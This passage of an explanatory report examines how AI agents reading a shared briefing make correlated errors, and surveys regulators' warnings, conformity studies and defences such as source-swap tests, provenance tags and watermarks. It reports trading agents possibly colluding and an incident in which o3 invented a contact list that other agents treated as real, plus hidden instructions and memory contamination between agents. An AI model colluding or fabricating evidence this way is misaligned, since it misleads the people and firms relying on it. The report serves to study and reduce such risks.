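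Their theory shows that more correlated information does not always make larger runs possible. In their example, two depositors each get good, middling or bad news. A depositor stays after good news and leaves after bad news, so the size of the run depends on what depositors with middling news do. Suppose it becomes rarer for one to get good news and the other bad, but more common for one to get good news and the other middling. The correlation rises, yet a depositor with middling news now has more reason to think the other has good news and will stay.

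A bank run is easier to sustain when each depositor thinks it more likely that the others have seen exactly the same news. If the depositors are agents that all read the same briefing, and all know that they did, they can be certain of this. That shared knowledge can also make it easier for everyone to keep their money in the bank, so the effect on the bank depends on what the agents expect one another to do.

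### What financial authorities have concluded

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together regulators from major economies. In a 2024 report quoted by Investment Executive, before AI agents were widespread, it warned that common AI models and data sources could make trading, lending and pricing more correlated and amplify market stress. In October 2025, the FSB published a report on how to monitor such risks. According to A-Team Insight, it recommends that supervisors look for reliance on common data or pre-trained models that could lead firms to herd.

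In April 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* said that AI could make markets more efficient, but warned that firms using more advanced AI to trade might take increasingly correlated positions and act alike in a crisis.

A year later, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reported little evidence that firms were using advanced AI for core trading, investment, lending or insurance decisions. One reason was that firms considered the systems too hard to interpret and predict. The committee still expected the risks to grow, possibly fast. It also noted that a firm deciding whether to use agents may ignore the harm to everyone else from a market more prone to sharp movements.

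By November 2026, agents had become more common in finance, but mostly with limited powers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's conduct regulator. Among firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% used agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% used agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% used agents with broad autonomy. These figures count firms, not trades, so they do not show how much of any market the agents could move.

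The committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited. But it warned that agents responding to similar information could speed up movements of deposits and investments, even if each one worked as its owner intended. The same month, committee member Jonathan Hall warned that trading agents might collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The collusion he describes resembles what Anthropic saw in its pricing game.

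Existing rules mostly make each firm responsible for its own systems, which does not address harm from many well-run systems acting together. Business Quarter reports that the FSB's 12 practices for adopting AI cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident management. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* describes a June 2026 speech in which Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor, said that its frameworks were not designed for autonomous agents. She also considered it unrealistic to have a person approve everything these agents do.

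The evidence that AI agents would herd in a financial crisis still comes from simulations. Breeden's (2026) letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, describes work with other countries' authorities to find out when trading agents herd and whether giving them different objectives would help. In one of these efforts, Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in simulated markets. The Bank of England runs it with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks.

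## How to measure dependence on a source and reduce it

To find out how much a shared briefing influenced agents' decisions, someone has to change the briefing and compare the decisions agents make with each version. A record of the original decisions is not enough, because the agents might have agreed without the briefing.

### Swapping the source

The test works like a randomised trial:

1. Record the independent baseline by asking the agents for a decision before they can see the source or one another.
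2. Generate several versions of the source. For example, have ten models write the morning briefing from the same news.
3. Assign each agent to one version at random.
4. Compare how much the decisions vary between versions with how much they vary in total.

The error correlation *r* is the share of the total variance in the agents' decisions that lies between versions of the briefing. If the briefing has no influence, agents will say yes about equally often whichever version they read, and *r* will be near 0. If they obey it, all the agents who read the same version will decide alike, and *r* will be 1. The agents all face the same question with the same right answer, so a correlation between their decisions is also a correlation between their errors.

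Suppose 500 purchasing agents decide whether to leave a solvent supplier, with 50 agents on each of ten versions, and half say yes. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance of one decision is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The share saying yes has a standard deviation of 0.2 across versions, so its variance is 0.04.

Some of that variance is sampling noise, because groups of 50 would differ a little even if they all read the same text. If *V* is the real variance between versions, the decisions within a version have an average variance of 0.25 − *V*, and averaging over 50 agents divides this by 50. So

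0.04 = *V* + (0.25 − *V*)/50

This gives *V* ≈ 0.036 and *r* = *V*/0.25 ≈ 0.14. By the formula for the effective number of agents, 1,000 agents that all read one version count as about 7 independent ones.

Ten versions give only a rough estimate. If the true yes-rates roughly follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for *r* runs from about 0.06 to 0.52, so the thousand agents could count as anything from 2 to 17 independent ones. Splitting the same 500 agents among 50 versions, ten to each, would narrow the interval to about 0.07 to 0.28 at the same underlying *r*. Repeating the test on many questions also helps, as long as the variance between versions is calculated separately for each question.

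Comparing the agents' choices with a no-briefing baseline shows how much the briefing steers them. If 30% of the agents would have left the supplier without a briefing and 50% leave after reading one, the briefing has raised the share that leaves by 20 percentage points, regardless of how much its versions differ.

### What the comparison misses

An error that appears in every version causes no variation between versions. If all ten briefings omit a report that the supplier has found new funding, *r* could be zero even though every agent makes the same mistake. Comparing the decisions with the baseline would show that they had shifted, but only the eventual outcome would show that the shift was an error.

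The choice of versions therefore determines what the test can detect. If one model writes all ten, they differ only in that model's random choices. If ten different models write them, the test can also detect the effect of each model's slant. Giving the writers different documents lets it detect dependence on the documents.

The comparison also misses mistakes that come from the agents' own model, because the agents make those mistakes whichever briefing they read, and even without one. The figure of 7 is therefore an upper limit, apart from sampling error.

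The test groups also have to stay separate. *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* (2026), a post on the blog tianpan.co, warns that groups can contaminate each other through a shared memory store. If agents on one version read notes written by agents on another, the two groups' decisions become more alike, and the test will usually understate the source's influence.

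A result for one model may not apply to another. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026) measured how far one model's opinion shifts after it sees another's. Most influence scores exceeded 0.5, but models that persuaded others well were often hard to persuade. One model looked resistant only because much of the influence on it pushed it away from the other model's opinion. A firm that changes its agents' model should therefore repeat the test.

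### A private judgement before the source

Recording each agent's judgement before it reads the source also preserves some independent evidence. Reid and colleagues recommend a similar measure for groups, in which agents give their first answers without seeing one another's.

The system has to store and use these first answers, because an agent may abandon its first answer even when it still has that answer in context. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small models answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six simulated peers and asked again, with each model's first answer still in the conversation. When three peers gave the right answer and the other three gave different wrong ones, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, they abandoned 62.9%.

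The unanimous peers also homogenized the mistakes. Of the answers that were already wrong, 56.8% changed to the peers' wrong answer.

A buying group could store the answers its agents give before reading the briefing and alert a person whenever the briefing reverses more than, say, a fifth of them. This requires an extra decision from every agent. The first answers also don't reflect accurate news that appears only in the briefing, so they are better used to trigger an alert than to overrule the briefing.

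### Resistance and openness to correction

A simpler idea is to instruct agents to stand by their own answers. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested how such instructions trade receptivity for resistance. They asked 23 models the same questions twice, first without peer answers and then after telling each model that four peers agreed on a different answer. Resistance is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when the peers are wrong. Receptivity is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when the peers are right.

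Without any special instruction, models resisted least on the questions they could not check for themselves:

| Type of question | Resistance | Receptivity |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice (MMLU) | 74.9% | 59.6% |
| Hard science, multiple choice (GPQA) | 41.1% | 70.0% |
| Recall of single facts (SimpleQA) | 17.8% | 94.3% |

They then tested six ways of reducing conformity. Five asked for an immediate answer, and each of these raised resistance only by lowering receptivity. Plotted against each other, the results lay close to a straight line for each type of question. These are four of the six on the general-knowledge questions:

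| Method | Change in resistance, percentage points | Change in receptivity, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to reflect on its answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Tell it to change its answer only for a reason it can name | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Add a peer that gives a second wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Ask it to reason before answering | +2.6 | +2.2 |

The instruction about naming a reason was designed to improve both measures, but it lowered receptivity, as the other instructions did. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a model with only its own answer and its peers' answers cannot tell which is right. An instruction can make it favour its own answer or theirs, but cannot help it identify the right one.

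Whether an agent should resist a source more depends on how reliable the source is. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time alone and its errors are independent of the source's. Given the changes in the table, asking it to reflect makes it more accurate only if the source is right less than about 55% of the time. If a briefing is right 90% of the time, agents would benefit less from it when asked to reflect, though their errors might become less correlated.

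Reasoning was the exception because it can supply new evidence. It raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6 on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. It had no clear effect on either for subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing the pattern, but an independent rater using their written rule placed 56 of the 57 in the same group. They expect that looking up a fact or running a tool would help in the same way, but have not tested this. A purchasing agent could similarly check the firm's own delivery records before accepting a claim in the briefing.

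Qu and colleagues also found that step-by-step reasoning and reflection made their models less open to correction. With reflection, the models abandoned 41.2% of their correct answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong answer, down from 63.9%. But they also corrected fewer of their wrong answers when their peers unanimously gave the right one, 33.4% instead of 52.7%.

Their main conclusion is that models are easier to mislead than to correct. Models abandoned correct answers 47.3 percentage points more often when their peers were unanimously wrong than when their peers were split, but corrected wrong answers only 18.8 points more often when their peers were unanimously right. The researchers point out that the questions a model first gets wrong are probably harder, which may limit how much its peers can help.

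The comparison also favours this conclusion because the split group already leaned towards the right answer. Three peers in that group were right and no wrong answer had more than one supporter, so going from three right peers to none is a bigger change than going from three to six. Without that baseline, the gap is much smaller, with the models abandoning 62.9% of their correct answers and correcting 51.5% of their wrong ones. The models in the Hussain and Nielbo study, which were larger, corrected more of their wrong answers than they abandoned of their correct ones on all three types of question. The evidence for a trade-off between resistance and openness is therefore stronger than the evidence that models are generally easier to mislead than to correct.

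Choosing a better model may reduce some kinds of influence. Hussain and Nielbo found that more accurate models conformed less on the multiple-choice questions, while model size made no difference. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) found that stronger models abandon their positions less often under unanimous opposition, but warns that models may reject valid corrections because these are far from their prior beliefs. In *Under the Influence* (2026), malicious advice significantly reduced agents' performance on practical tasks such as web navigation, and agents that did well without advice were not clearly more resistant to it. That comparison used 18 results, so it could have missed a moderate link.

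Tests of a defence should measure how agents respond to both good and bad influence. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) separately measures how well an agent tells the two apart and how readily it gives in overall. The paper uses this method to test an instruction that agents change an answer only after a fresh check or for reasons they can verify.

### Less communication

DarkForest, the method by Li and colleagues that discounts correlated votes, limits what agents learn from one another. Three agents answer a question privately. A program extracts each answer and the agent's stated confidence, then groups matching answers. Each distinct answer gets a score:

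score = *R* × the sum over its supporters of (reliability × format penalty × correlation discount × confidence factor)

*R* is how often this combination of agents has been right before. The confidence factor is limited to the range 0.5 to 1.5, so a confident agent can't dominate. A coordinator then receives the question with a short summary of the answers and scores, usually without the agents' reasoning. If the coordinator chooses an answer that conflicts with a strongly supported one, a fixed rule can override that choice.

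Li and colleagues compared DarkForest with other methods, including debate and a plain majority vote, using the same small models. In a debate, agents read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. The majority vote uses the same three private answers as DarkForest.

| Task | Debate | Majority vote | DarkForest | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH) | 57.4% | 71.8% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
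| Programming (HumanEval) | 64.0% | 68.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 55.9% | 53.0% | 58.4% | 55.9% |
| Hard science (GPQA) | 35.9% | 40.4% | 39.9% | 40.4% |
| Finance (FinQA, final answers) | 3.7% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| Law (LegalBench) | 57.6% | 65.0% | 68.0% | 69.0% |

A simple vote without discussion beat debate on five of the six tasks, which is the clearest evidence for less communication. DarkForest did better than the vote on five, and where it came second to another method, the difference was between one and five questions. It also used fewer tokens than methods with a lot of communication. On the mathematics problems, it used 4,700 tokens per question, compared with 13,800 for a method that passes messages along a network of agents.

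DarkForest outperformed the majority vote partly because it set its weights using between 50 and 114 questions with known answers for each task, which the majority vote did not have. A firm would need similar past cases to set weights for its own agents, and it would have none for a new kind of crisis. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the gain for larger models is unclear.

The discount for correlated agents may also be too strong. In the earlier example, two agents are each right 80% of the time, and 84% of the time when they agree, which gives a discount factor of 0.2. If DarkForest applies it to both votes, the pair scores 0.84 × (0.16 + 0.16) ≈ 0.27, assuming equal confidence. A lone agent that is right 60% of the time would score 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and win, although the pair is more likely to be right. Discounting only the second vote would avoid this.

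A thousand purchasing agents that read the same briefing still share its mistakes even if they answer privately. To avoid this, they have to answer before reading the briefing or use different sources.

### Several independently built sources

If a thousand agents are divided evenly among ten briefings with independent errors, an error in one briefing reaches only a hundred of them. With *r* = 0.14 among agents on the same briefing, the thousand count as about 66 independent agents, instead of the 7 they would count as if they all read one briefing.

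This gain depends on the briefings being independent. Suppose all ten also share an error with the same variance as each one's own error, perhaps because they rely on the same news agency. The thousand agents then count as about 7 independent agents, compared with 4 if they all read one briefing. Using a different model for each briefing would not remove this shared error. Mixing models also did not prevent the problems that Ganesh and colleagues found in groups with a coordinator. The theoretical advantage of local sources came from training on people who know the subject.

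To help, a second source also has to be right when the first is wrong. When Hussain and Nielbo added one peer with the correct answer to a wrong majority, the share of correct answers that models abandoned fell by 7.5 percentage points on general-knowledge questions and 16 points on single-fact questions. A peer that disagreed with the majority but gave another wrong answer helped little or not at all.

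Separate sources cost more because several companies have to gather and check the same news. If those companies split a fixed budget, each source may also be less accurate. Ten briefings can still be worthwhile when someone relies on the agents' combined judgment.

### Records of origin and warnings

Recording where texts come from helps an agent see when two of them share a source. Reid and colleagues recommend taint tracing, in which the system tags each piece of information with its origin and copies the tag to everything derived from it. If the agent's note that a supplier is late still carries the tags of the briefing and the port authority, a later reader won't mistake it for the firm's own experience. The reader can also count twenty notes with the same tags as one source.

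Reid and colleagues describe a case in which such a record might have helped. In the AI Village, a public experiment, agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it was not real. A tag showing that Sonnet had just created the file, without any source, would have distinguished it from a real list. Using models from different companies did not prevent the error.

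A warning label is simpler than a full record. Shub Argha reports in *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default* that a warning at the top of stored text reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The warning told agents that another agent wrote the text and that it may be out of date. If those rates applied to a thousand readers, the warning would protect 555 of them and leave 333 contaminated.

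The original account of this test is the abstract of a conference talk by Argha, who works for the agent-software company Arcade.dev. The abstract does not name the models, give the number of trials or define the kind of contamination. Argha also acknowledges that some attacks remain unsolved. The Agentic AI Foundation's *your agents memory is a software supply chain* repeats the figures and calls the result a large improvement but "a terrible security boundary".

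Neither account reports whether warned agents also ignored more true notes. The trade-off between resistance and openness suggests that they might, since the same warning applies to good and bad notes. *ARGUS* (2026) similarly objects to treating everything an agent reads as untrusted, because the agent often needs that material to work out what a user wants. It instead lets a text support an action only if the system can trace the action to evidence that belongs to the task.

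Argha also proposes rating how risky a note could be and linking the note to the exact files it was based on. If one of those files changes, the system can detect that the note may be out of date. This works only if every program that handles the note preserves the links.

Records of origin can also make agents trust a source too much. In Qu and colleagues' study, models followed peers more often when they had labels such as "team leader", whether the peers were right or wrong. Raising the number of labelled peers from one to five increased how often models followed them by about 30 percentage points when the peers were right and 28 when they were wrong. An agent should therefore use a record to find and check the evidence, not as a sign of quality. A record from another organisation may itself need checking, because, as the Agentic AI Foundation notes, a log is only as trustworthy as the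 party that kept it.

### Watermarks

A watermark identifies text as the work of a particular model without a separate record. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model chooses slightly more often from one half. Suppose 50% of the words in ordinary text come from the favoured half, compared with 60% in watermarked text. A watermarked 200-word briefing would then contain about 120 favoured words, which a detector with the key could count. Ordinary text of the same length would reach that count only about 0.3% of the time.

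The signal is weak in short texts and fades when another model rewrites them. In a 20-word note, the expected count is 12, which ordinary text reaches about a quarter of the time. If the purchasing agent writes that note in its own words, the signal largely disappears, but the briefing's error remains. Reid and colleagues suggest rephrasing messages between agents to disrupt hidden instructions, which would also disturb a watermark and could remove it.

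Watermarks therefore work better for the training path, where a developer collects long texts and wants to know how many came from models. But the developer still needs a detector for every model whose text it might collect, and a company that releases its model's parameters can't force others to keep the watermark. A watermark also doesn't show whether a text is true or which documents the text is based on.

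### Limits on reuse

A limit on reuse caps how many agents read a source's text or how often they can pass it on. If only half of the thousand agents read the briefing, its error contributes half as much to their average and a quarter as much to the variance of that average. If *r* = 0.14 among the readers and the other agents' total errors are equally large, the thousand count as about 27 independent agents instead of 7. However, 500 firms go without the briefing's information.

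Limiting reposts can do less harm because every agent can still read the original. In the earlier bankruptcy example, lowering the share of convinced agents that get the rumour into another widely read text from 2% to 1% cuts the reproduction number from 1.15 to 0.65, and it dies out. The limit also slows true warnings, so a system might let agents repost a claim freely once they have checked it against a separate record.

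A developer can reduce dependence through training by limiting how much of a dataset comes from one model and keeping the original human data. When outputs reach agents through their context, a memory store can limit how many related notes one search returns, but it needs records of where notes came from to recognise rewritten copies.

### Corrections that reach every past reader

A corrected briefing informs everyone who opens the new edition, but it doesn't change the notes and orders that agents based on the old one. In a full recall, the provider identifies who received the false claim, sends them the correction with its evidence, and asks for confirmation. Each firm then finds the notes that carry the claim's tag, withdraws them, and reviews the decisions that relied on them.

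Reid and colleagues recommend a similar process for tools in public directories, so that an operator can quickly withdraw a compromised tool and notify the agents that use it. They also propose saved checkpoints and cancellation periods, which give firms time to reverse a mistaken decision. Once a firm's agent has committed to an order with another firm, the first firm can't undo the order alone.

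Agents may not accept a correction. When Qu and colleagues showed models the right answer from six peers, the models stayed wrong on almost half of the questions they had missed, either keeping their answer or switching to another wrong one. This figure is only a rough guide, because the peers gave no reasons and the models' mistakes were their own, not caused by a source. Reid and colleagues note that conformity tests measure how easily agents adopt a wrong answer, not how firmly they hold it afterwards. A source-swap test could measure this by sending a correction to half of the agents on each version and comparing their later decisions with the baseline.

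For this to work, the provider has to keep a list of readers, and that list may reveal what each firm is researching or buying. If agents learned the error through training, their developers would also have to retrain or replace the models.

### Who can act on the measurements

The 2026 framework by Reid and colleagues sorts deployments by how much common governance the agents have, because that determines who can apply a remedy:

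- **One organisation governs every agent.** It can run the whole source-swap test, require private first answers and change any agent that depends too heavily on the source.
- **Several organisations share a framework.** Their agreement, or the platform they use, can require joint tests, common records of origin and data for monitoring the whole population.
- **Agents meet in an open environment.** Nobody can impose rules on all of them. A firm can restrict what its own agent may do, or let it use only sources and tools that follow voluntary standards.

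The framework treats correlated decisions as a risk that becomes important once agents from several organisations share an environment. It also covers agents linked only because one agent's output becomes another's input. Reid and colleagues identify risks that neither individual firms nor voluntary groups can control, but they do not make policy recommendations.

Dependence is difficult to measure without cooperation. In the case of the thousand firms, each firm knows what its own agent decided, but no one can detect a correlation from a single agent's decision. The information company knows who read which version, but not what the readers then did.

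| Who | What they can measure | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Source provider | How versions differ and, if readers report back, how decisions differ | The number of versions, origin records and corrections |
| Deployer | How far the source moves its own agents from their private judgements | The agents' sources, tools, memory and freedom to act |
| Platform or regulator | Whether decisions at many firms move together | Reporting duties, joint tests, and limits or pauses when too many agents act at once |

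A provider could solve part of this problem with subscription terms that require readers to accept random assignment and report their decisions. The provider would then publish *r* for each kind of decision. An outside auditor would have to check these figures, because a provider that sells influence over many decisions has little reason to report that its readers have become too dependent.

A deployer has a different reason to hold back, which is that most of the damage from simultaneous mistakes falls on others. It can justify paying for a private judgement or a second source if an error would be expensive for it, but it has little reason to pay to keep the whole group independent.

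That leaves platforms and regulators to deal with the common risk. Reid and colleagues propose detecting collusion by monitoring synchronised price changes and correlated supply or demand across firms, with automatic pauses when these become extreme. The same data could indicate when to run a source-swap test, but synchronised orders alone would not show that a shared source caused them. A regulator could require the test for widely used sources in markets it supervises, but it would need other authorities to cooperate if the provider or many of the source's readers were outside its jurisdiction.
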